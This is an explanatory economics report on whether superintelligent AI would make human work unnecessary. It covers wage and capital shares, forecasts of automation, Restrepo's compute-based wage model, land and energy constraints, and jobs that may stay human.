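# Whether superintelligent AI would make people unnecessary, and how they would be provided for

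## How people get their income today, and what AI could change

Most adults below retirement age live on what they earn from work. Other people pay for this work because they want it done and have no cheaper way to get it. If artificial intelligence (AI) enables machines to do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people, the economy might keep growing with hardly anyone employed, and households would need another source of income. Economists, AI researchers and politicians disagree about whether this will happen, how soon, and what should replace wages.

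People often say that AI will leave humans "out of the loop". A person is in the loop when a decision or a piece of work cannot go ahead without their contribution or approval, so the phrase covers both doing work and making decisions, and people can lose one without the other. A warehouse worker who walks a route planned by software does necessary work but decides almost nothing. A doctor who must sign off on a machine's diagnosis still decides, though the machine has done most of the work. People lose their pay when their work is no longer needed. If they no longer make the decisions, they lose their say, including over how much support goes to people without pay.

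Children and pensioners already live without working, many of them well. Being unneeded therefore does not by itself make a person poor, but it does make that person dependent on whoever pays.

### Wages, returns on capital and transfers

Households get income in three main ways. Employers pay wages and contribute to insurance and pensions. Owners of capital receive interest, dividends and rent. Capital here means everything productive other than labor, such as machines, buildings, chips and software, and the ownership claims on it. Governments provide transfers, such as old-age pensions, unemployment insurance, and medical care for the old and the poor, without receiving work or the use of property in return.

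In the US national accounts for 2024, pay and employer contributions made up about three fifths of personal income, transfers a little under a fifth, and interest and dividends about a sixth. Most of the rest went to landlords and to the self-employed, whose earnings mix pay for work with a return on what they own. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, July 2026* (2026) reports that households were saving at a rate of $712 billion a year, or 3.0 percent of their income after tax. That implies an after-tax income of roughly $24 trillion a year, or close to $70,000 for each resident. Income before tax rose 0.7 percent in October alone, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

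Personal income figures leave out capital gains and the profits that companies keep, so they understate what owners get. Transfers include Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programs, which pay hospitals and doctors rather than patients. The government funds much of its transfers by taxing wages, so a collapse in wages would also reduce the funding for payments meant to make up for it.

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent through most of recorded history. It has recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming, though it is lower and has changed less across the whole US economy. Part of the rise to 44 percent came before today's AI existed,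 so that figure alone does not show that AI has begun to displace workers.

### AGI, superintelligence and full automation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people are paid for, including physical work when it controls robots. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. AGI is the important threshold for wages, because a machine can compete for a job once it matches the worker at lower cost. Superintelligence matters more for who makes decisions, because people would have a reason to defer to it even where the law lets them overrule it.

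In Washington, "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second, broader meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new name covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as AI, including the most modest, and that the statutes keep the old wording for now. Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This report uses "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense, as did Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, when he urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI (quoted in Giella, 2026).

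Unlike AGI, which is a kind of machine, full automation is a state of the whole economy. Trammell defines it as an economy where capital is abundant and machines can produce every good or service, or a close substitute for it. Under this definition, some people could still work, even at high pay. Some jobs, such as playing professional sport or giving concerts, may stay human because audiences want a human there. That would prevent full automation only if buyers quickly shifted their spending to human-made goods and services as machine-made ones became plentiful. Even with AGI, capital could fall short of the abundance this definition requires for years, if chips and robots stayed too scarce to do most of the world's work.

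### Hammers and hands

Whether workers gain from machines depends on a distinction that Trammell introduces with hammers and hands. Suppose a town has ten carpenters and eight hammers, and a carpenter can do nothing without a hammer. Two carpenters stand idle and will accept low pay to get a hammer, so most of the income goes to the hammer owners. If the owners then buy four more hammers, two hammers lie unused, and the owners undercut one another until hiring a hammer costs almost nothing. The owners now earn less than they did with eight hammers, and the carpenters keep nearly all the income.

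Capital and labor in this town are gross complements: accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income. They are gross substitutes if accumulating capital raises it. To get substitutes, let the hammers swing themselves, each doing exactly what a carpenter does in a day. With ten carpenters and ten such machines, the owners receive half the income. With ninety machines they receive nine tenths. More machines no longer make hands scarce, so the carpenters' pay has no reason to rise as output multiplies. (Whether it falls depends on what the machines cost, a matter for the theory of wages.)

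Real economies lie between these extremes, and economists describe where with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If capital per worker rises by 1 percent, the return on a unit of capital falls by 1/σ percent relative to the wage, so capital's total income changes by about 1 − 1/σ percent relative to labor's. If σ is one half, capital's relative income falls by 1 percent, so owners receive a smaller share of total income as they accumulate capital. If σ is 2, it rises by half a percent. The dividing line between these cases is σ = 1, where the shares don't change.

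The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labor, has long been above 1, so that wealth keeps accumulating unless wars or taxes intervene. Trammell thinks this is wrong about the past and probably right about the future. The evidence for his view of the past is strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. The kinds of innovations people make also support it. In an economy where a hundred workers and a thousand robots do the same work, improving the robots by 1 percent is worth ten times as much as improving the workers by 1 percent, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In fact, most innovations save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input.

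All of that evidence, though, comes from machines that needed people to work with them. It explains why two centuries of machinery raised wages, but it cannot settle what machines that work without people would do. Trammell allows for two outcomes. If AI makes many things cheap but people remain necessary for some important goods and services, demand for their work could soar, and labor's share of income could even rise. If AI removes the last places where labor limits production, additional robots remain useful however many there already are, and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100%.

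### The worry since 1821

People have feared that machines will leave workers with nothing to sell since the beginning of industrial economics. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, at first held that machinery benefits everyone. He retracted this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821).

Ricardo used an example to show that a machine can benefit its owner while hurting workers. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year on food and necessities for the workers. They produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year, the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. By the end of that year, the workers have produced a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 in food and necessities. After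 the capitalist takes the usual £2,000 in profit, £5,500 is left to pay workers, down from £13,000. The capitalist has lost nothing, but more than half the workers have no employer. Ricardo did not conclude that the state should hold machines back. He thought that would send capital abroad, and that cheaper goods would in time let owners save more and hire again.

In 1930, at the start of the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* about "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a passing phase. He expected that within a hundred years, living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, a fifteen-hour week would be enough, and the hard problem would be how to fill the free time. American incomes have since risen into that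 range, but the full-time week is still about forty hours, largely because people chose to buy more things.

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, was gloomier. In the early 1980s he compared workers with farm horses, which tractors had first made less important and then replaced altogether. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Cheaper horses would not have helped for long, because once a tractor could do the work for less than the price of a horse's feed, farmers had no reason to keep the horse. The comparison is useful for understanding the economics of replacement, but it fits people poorly in almost every other way, since people can learn new trades, own property and vote.

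So far people have fared better than horses, which machines largely replaced. Around 1900 roughly four in ten American workers were on farms. Today fewer than two in a hundred are, and workers have moved into other jobs. Machines took over some tasks and made the remaining ones more valuable. Cheaper food and cloth left households with money for other things, which created jobs making them, and entirely new occupations appeared. Fears of permanent unemployment were wrong about workers as a class, though they were often right about particular people. English handloom weavers saw their pay collapse in the first half of the nineteenth century, and many never found work as good.

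In each of these cases, people could still find work only because they could do something machines could not. Full automation, by definition, would leave no such work. The many past false alarms are therefore good evidence about the effects of partial automation, but weak evidence about the effects of full automation.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The prominent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast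 for the first of these milestones had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In even their most aggressive earlier forecast, that figure had a chance of less than 4 percent. This is a reason to revise their forecasts, but it rests largely on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

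Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mostly about how far AI systems could go in repeatedly improving their own software with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this process will go far within about three years. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent and finds the evidence too thin for a higher estimate. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the discussion, takes a position between theirs and expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

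The two dates are for slightly different things. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 covers only white-collar work, not physical work, so it could come true while builders, nurses and cooks still had jobs. The gap between the dates still matters for any plan to support people. An accountant aged 50 in 2026 would be 64 in Erdil's median year, and close to retirement. Under the 2027 forecast, a machine could do the accountant's whole job before they turned 52.

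Forecasts have become shorter since 2023, when 2,778 AI researchers answered a survey that Trammell cites. Their median date for machines able to automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. Most of the progress behind the shorter forecasts came after that survey.

Jobs also do not disappear as soon as a machine can do them. In a July talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan still expects jobs to change radically and people to have to adapt a great deal. Before AI can replace workers, firms have to reorganize and somebody has to build the robots and data centers, so a forecast of when AI will be able to do a job gives only the earliest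 date the job could disappear.

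## How wages are set when a machine can do the same work

When a machine can do someone's job, its owner still has to decide whether to use it there or somewhere else. The capacity to run AI is limited at any moment, so an hour of it used for bookkeeping cannot also be used to design a medicine. The opportunity cost is what the owner gives up by choosing one use over another, and most arguments about wages after AGI depend on how large it will be.

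### Comparative advantage

Ricardo used opportunity cost in 1817 to explain why England could gain by trading cloth for Portuguese wine even if Portugal could make both with less labor. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would to do it. Everyone therefore has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than others at everything.

The economist Noah Smith applied the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026). A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. AI could be in the same position. In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 worth of care in an hour and a human doctor provides $200 worth. But the computers that run the AI doctor could instead run an AI electrical engineer,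 whose work is worth $2,000 an hour. Using them for medicine would waste $1,000 an hour, so it makes sense to have the human doctor see the patient.

Smith accepts that AI may come to outdo people at every task, but argues that people would keep their jobs because AI is limited by compute, the computing capacity available to run it, and human brains use none. Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap to matter. Smith replied that a richer society would also want more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using compute would keep rising however much of it there was.

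The example shows that the human doctor would have work, but not how well it would pay. As compute grows, machines finish the most valuable engineering projects and move on to lesser ones. Suppose another hour of engineering is now worth only $800. A clinic can then get a machine appointment for $800, so a human appointment that is a fifth as good can fetch no more than $160. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trading, but pay can still be too low to buy food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle can't be used to predict how many jobs there will be either. To predict wages, we need to know what a unit of compute is worth.

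### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives that value. (Restrepo also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The model begins with an equation for each kind of work:

work done = labor + compute ÷ α

α is the amount of compute a machine needs to do what a person does in an hour. If no machine can do the task, α is infinite. AGI means that α is finite for every task, though it can still be very large. An AI therapist, for example, might need enormous amounts of compute to make up for not being human. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy machines use.

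Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output, and that workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output because markets are competitive. In *Discussion*, the published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete. But they show that this matters little, because output can grow indefinitely as long as machines can do enough kinds of work.

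In a simple example of the model, an economy produces only crates of food. Each crate needs one hour of growing and one hour of driving. A machine needs 2 units of compute to do an hour of growing and 3 units to do an hour of driving. People supply 100 hours of each. Without machines, they produce 100 crates and receive all of them as wages.

Growing and driving are both bottleneck work, which means work that must keep expanding, or else become ever more costly, if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, by contrast, can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows without limit. (The economist Andrey Fradkin reports, in a podcast with Seth Benzell, that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper wanted another word. To most of them a "bottleneck" was a small step that AI cannot yet do by itself, such as supplying a bank account number.)

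Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If machines did all the growing and people did all the driving, the harvest would expand with compute while the number of driving hours stayed at 100. Food would pile up on the farms, and driving would become so valuable that moving some compute into it would raise output. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices at which the small country trades. In Restrepo's model, machines are the large country and people are the small one.

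Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, an hour of human driving is worth exactly as much as the 3 units of compute it saves. Labor and compute can then be added together, and output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H) + S

where Q is the total amount of compute and H is the amount it would take to replace the people who work alongside machines. A is the output from one more unit of compute. S is the contribution of people whose best use is supplementary work that machines leave to them, and it always stays below what the compute needed to replace them could produce.

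In the food economy, a crate takes 5 units of compute, so one unit produces one fifth of a crate (A). The 100 hours of growing save 200 units of compute and the 100 hours of driving save 300, so human work saves 500 in total (H). There is no supplementary work yet. If 1,000 units of compute are available (Q), output is 1,500 ÷ 5, or 300 crates. Drivers save 3 units an hour, so they earn 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 crates an hour. Growers save 2 and earn 0.4. Anyone who can do both jobs will drive, because people earn most in the task where they save the most compute.

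Now suppose the economy also has singers, and that an equally appealing machine concert would use 20 units of compute an hour, enough to produce 4 crates. If audiences pay singers 1 crate an hour, nobody will spend the compute, and the singers keep their jobs. If growing demand pushed their pay above 4 crates, machine concerts would become worthwhile and would bring it back down. Supplementary work can therefore provide steady employment, but it doesn't escape the cap on wages. (Which jobs might be of this kind is a separate question.)

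The cap on wages does not rise as compute accumulates, so nearly all of the additional output goes to whoever owns the compute. Workers in the food economy receive a third of output with 1,000 units of compute, about 5 percent with 10,000, and about half a percent with 100,000. Their share approaches zero as compute grows further, though each worker earns as much as before.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research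 group's estimates, AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the increase would take roughly 12 to 17 years from 2023, the date of the 10²¹ estimate. It would take less time if AI could do a person's work with less computation than a brain uses.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin doubt that a result about the infinite future is much help in predicting the next hundred years. Benzell gives a better than 90 percent chance that labor's share of income will fall steeply within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, but less than a 10 percent chance that it will drop below 1 percent.

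### What cheaper AI does to pay

In Restrepo's model, the effect of cheaper AI on wages depends on whether AI gets cheaper at everything or only at some things. The table shows what happens to the food economy, without singers, in four cases.

| Case | Output (crates) | Driver's hourly pay | Grower's hourly pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 1,000 units of compute | 300 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
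| Ten times as much compute | 2,100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Machines need a tenth of the compute for both tasks | 2,100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Machines need a tenth of the compute for driving only | 535 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 19% |

If automating both tasks takes a tenth as much compute, an hour of driving saves 0.3 units of compute instead of 3, but each unit produces 2 crates instead of 0.2. The two changes cancel, so the driver still earns 0.6 crates an hour. If only driving takes a tenth as much compute, an hour of driving again saves 0.3 units, but each unit is worth only slightly more than twice what it was. Drivers lose more than three quarters of their pay, and growers earn more than twice as much. Drivers who could retrain as growers would be better off.

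Recent price data look more like the last row. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Meanwhile, food and housing have stayed expensive. If AI had become cheaper at producing everything, the price of machine work relative to other goods would not have changed, just as an hour of machine driving costs 0.6 crates in both the first and the third row. Because its relative price has fallen instead, people who sell only the kind of thinking that these tests measure face a rapidly falling cap on their pay.

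The cost of AI is also falling unevenly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that it falls 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of a given level of performance drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that level, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Answering a doctoral-level science exam question at 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance.

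None of these figures measures the cost of replacing an employee. Exam questions come with all the necessary information and a known answer, while most jobs also involve working out what the problem is, dealing with other people and checking the result. Prices may also understate what the technology costs to provide. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors have paid for some of the decline in prices.

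Wages could also rise after full automation if AI improves the way the economy uses all work, including human work. Restrepo considers this in a second version of the model, in which machines also do scientific research. A stock of knowledge multiplies both output and wages, and it grows with compute, though ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually adds a third of a percent to knowledge, wages grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 40 percent. Labor's share still goes to zero, but workers become much richer. To that extent, Smith's expectation of rising pay can survive full automation, but it depends on discoveries that make people's own work more productive, not only on cheaper machines.

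### Why total wages might not fall

Even without such discoveries, Restrepo argues, AGI cannot make workers as a group worse off than they were without it. The proof uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone", in which one grower and one driver, having left the automated economy, work together as people did before machines and produce one crate an hour. If the automated economy had been paying them less than that between them, their leaving would raise total output, because in a competitive economy pay equals what workers add. But a competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can raise output. So the pair must have been earning at least one crate an hour. In every row of the table, the two wages add up to exactly one.

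The same reasoning applies to any small but representative group of workers, and so to the sum of all wages. It does not hold for every individual, as the drivers in the last row show. It also compares the automated economy with one that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and see no guarantee that workers would gain by going from there to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

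The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People who leave for the zone must be able to take whatever else they need, and Benzell and Fradkin doubt they could. An automated economy might already have claimed the wood, metal and land. Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because building robots brings a better return. Benzell still sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

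Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. The paper also offers a weaker guarantee for that case, that wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would not fall. A worker who rents a home and owns no land could still be worse off, because the guarantee doesn't cover wages alone.

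### When land and energy run short

Barnett's case for very low wages starts from this gap in the proof. A standard formula for output, with land added, is

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Dᶜ

where T is the level of technology, L labor, K capital and D land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. AGI acts like an enormous increase in L, because every AI worker counts as labor. Capital can grow along with it, but land can't. Each worker, human or machine, then has less land to work with and adds less to output.

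If land receives a tenth of total income, multiplying labor and capital by 100 reduces the wage by 37 percent, a modest loss that a 58 percent improvement in technology would make up for. Pay measured in land falls much further. In this formula workers and landowners always receive the same fractions of output, so with 100 times as many workers on the same land, an hour's pay rents a hundredth as much of it. General technological progress doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. People need land for housing and food, so how well they live depends heavily on whether they can learn to use less of it, for example by growing more food per hectare.

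Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down until they barely covered the cost of staying alive. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor. AI workers would remain profitable as long as they earned back their running costs, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. Even on hardware no more efficient than the brain, they would get more done with the same energy, since they don't tire or lose concentration.

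Better technology could delay a fall in wages for a long time, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

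Barnett agrees that technology is still far from its physical limits, so those limits do little to support the 20-year figure. Over that period, the danger to wages is that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, railroads and power lines they would need to be productive. That could happen, but the same workers could also speed up construction and invention. The long-run argument is stronger, but it applies to a world with many more machines than any current forecast describes.

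Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they were still replaced. They needed city land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become worth more in other uses. Smith explains that feed was not the problem, since calories were getting cheaper. People and AI compete for energy in the same way. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into valuable computation, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford heating or food.

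Smith considers this possible but unlikely. Computing capacity requires chip factories as well as energy, and the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. As long as factories limit the growth of AI more than energy does, AI does not compete with people for what they need to live. Smith still thinks governments should limit how much land and energy data centers can use. In theory, a shortage of chips protects wages, while a shortage of land or energy undermines them. Barnett and Smith disagree less about this theory than about which input will run short.

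Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's company Mechanize, which works on automating labor, published their *Life after work* in 2025. It predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people would have income from other sources. Whether they would have that income depends on who owns the compute and what governments do with the proceeds.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

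In Restrepo's model, how a worker's pay changes during the transition from a world without AGI to complete automation depends on whether compute or algorithms are limiting automation.

Suppose first that the algorithms exist but compute is scarce. Firms then automate a task only once machines can do it as cheaply as people. Suppose also that accountants file returns, audit companies and advise clients, and that machines need the least compute for filing and the most for advice. Firms automate filing first. As they do, accountants' pay falls with the price of compute, and accountants gradually shift to auditing and advice. Once no accountants file returns, their pay recovers, because growing compute elsewhere in the economy makes their remaining work more valuable. The same happens with auditing. Machines begin giving advice when accountants' pay has risen to the cost of the compute needed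 to do it. From then on, accountants keep giving advice alongside machines, and their pay follows that cost. Nobody's wage drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

If instead compute is plentiful and the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as a method is found, and wages change in jumps. Suppose that machines in the food economy learn to grow crops before they learn to drive. Human driving then limits how much food can be delivered, so drivers earn the full value of each crate of food, while growers and owners of spare compute earn nothing. When someone finds an algorithm for driving, output immediately triples, and drivers' pay falls from 1 crate an hour to 0.6. Growers' pay rises from nothing to 0.4, because compute has become scarce again and their work saves some of it.

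When automation is limited by algorithms, pay always drops when machines learn the last task that a group of workers can do. Until then, those workers earn a premium because they are the only source of something everyone needs. High pay in a job that machines can't yet do therefore doesn't mean the job is safe. Restrepo expects this path to produce sharp inequality between people whose work machines have learned and people whose work they haven't, and sees risk-sharing among workers as a central policy question.

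For tasks like those in Roodman and Bye's tests, the present looks closer to the jagged path. If costs keep falling by a factor of 13 each year, a machine that costs a hundred times as much as a person to do a task today would cost the same as the person in under two years. Employers would therefore have a reason to switch soon after a machine is first shown to do the task.

Thompson and colleagues expect a slower mixture of the two paths. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks machines could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of AI has been falling much faster, but firms also have to pay to install a system and adapt it to their work, and those costs may not fall as fast. They also warn that compute may not keep growing as it has. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors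 shrank from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018, though the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms have done more than better hardware to offset scarce compute. Between 2014 and 2023, they had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the computation used to train language models, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

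## Work that might stay with people

A person might keep a job in an automated economy because the rest of production depends on something only people can do, because buyers want a human, or because the law requires one. How long each kind of job would last, and how many people it could support, depends largely on what buyers do with their money once machine-made goods are cheap.

### Weak links

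Most products take several kinds of work, and plenty of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce kinds weak links. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe output with a formula in which Xᵢ is the amount of each task:

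Y = (Σ Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and they assume it is below 1. Output then can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task, even if the supply of every other task is infinite. With two tasks and a σ of one half, the formula becomes simple. Suppose an economy produces only reports, and people supply 100 hours of writing and 100 hours of checking. Neither group can do the other's work. Then

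reports = writing × checking ÷ (writing + checking)

| Case | Writing | Checking | Reports | Pay for an hour of checking | Human checkers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Machines write | 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 0.83 | 91% |
| Machines write much more | 1,000,000 | 100 | just under 100 | almost 1 | almost 100% |
| Machines write and check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.25 | 5% |

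When machines multiply the amount of writing by ten, output less than doubles, but the checkers' pay more than triples. Further writing adds almost nothing to output, so the human writers' pay falls to less than 0.01 reports an hour and nearly all income goes to the checkers. Once machines can also check, a checker's pay drops back to where it started, much as drivers' pay fell in the food economy.

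The checkers' raise is an extreme case of the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has multiplied, or too few people would become musicians.

Weak links help explain why computers have changed the economy less than their speed would suggest. Jones, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), points out that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that this is because people still have to decide what to compute, and that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

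Jones and Tonetti simulate how long that could take. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These dates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic, and because both scenarios extrapolate from machines that could not reason. If the AI Futures Project is right about white-collar work, the weak links that consist of thinking could disappear within a few years, leaving only physical ones until robots catch up.

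People can also hold production back. In a conversation with Trammell, Patel suggested that firms will build whole production processes around AIs that work thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed that a person who does the last tenth of such a job could lower the speed or quality of the rest. A firm would then have a reason to redesign the work without that person, even if hiring them looked cheap.

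### When buyers want a human

Some goods change when a machine replaces the person who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist who is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. Imas includes teachers, nurses, therapists and clergy as well as performers and craftspeople. A doctor would belong to it even if machines did the paperwork and made the diagnosis, as long as patients would pay more to hear the result from a person. Imas notes that Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

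Imas expects this sector to grow because people buy different things as they get richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changing prices for about a quarter. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

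Imas also thinks people's desire to have what others lack is never satisfied. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not get it. This desire would help human workers only if machine-made goods can't be exclusive in the same way. To test this, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more.

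Other studies find that people rate the same work lower when they think a machine made it. The review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports this for paintings, music and news headlines. For paintings, it happens even when people say they can't tell human work from machine work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. However, people can give ratings and survey answers without spending any money.

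In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference with real money and 1,025 American participants. In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three short computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, then bid on games from other participants. An AI also designed games alone, from a single prompt and without being able to test them. Buyers named the most they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it. A randomly drawn price then decided whether they bought it, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

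Buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by 180 people in creative jobs, 51 of them in the video game industry, also fetched less than the AI's. Knowing who had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when buyers weren't told and 6.0 cents when they were. The designers had expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

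This is strong evidence against a general premium for human-made things, but it covers only one kind of product. An AI wrote the code for every game, and buyers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann think their result applies to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but they are less sure about stars in music or books. The results for art prints suggest that a maker's identity matters more when a buyer owns the only copy. Few people can earn a living making unique objects unless buyers want a great many of them.

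Restrepo assumes that a machine with enough compute can make up for not being human, even in care. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. Restrepo also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

The argument that superintelligent AI would make people unnecessary is convincing where people want a result, such as recovery from an illness, but it fails where a human is part of what they want. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, yet audiences still spend more on watching people play. Additional compute makes a program stronger without making its games more exciting to watch. People can be even harder to replace in worship, because some Jewish prayers require ten adults present,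 and a machine would not count as one of them however capable it was.

Sport, live performance and worship could stay with people indefinitely. Design and diagnosis probably won't stay with people for long once machines are clearly better at them. Nursing, teaching and therapy provide human company as well as a practical result, so machines may take over producing the result while people continue to provide the company.

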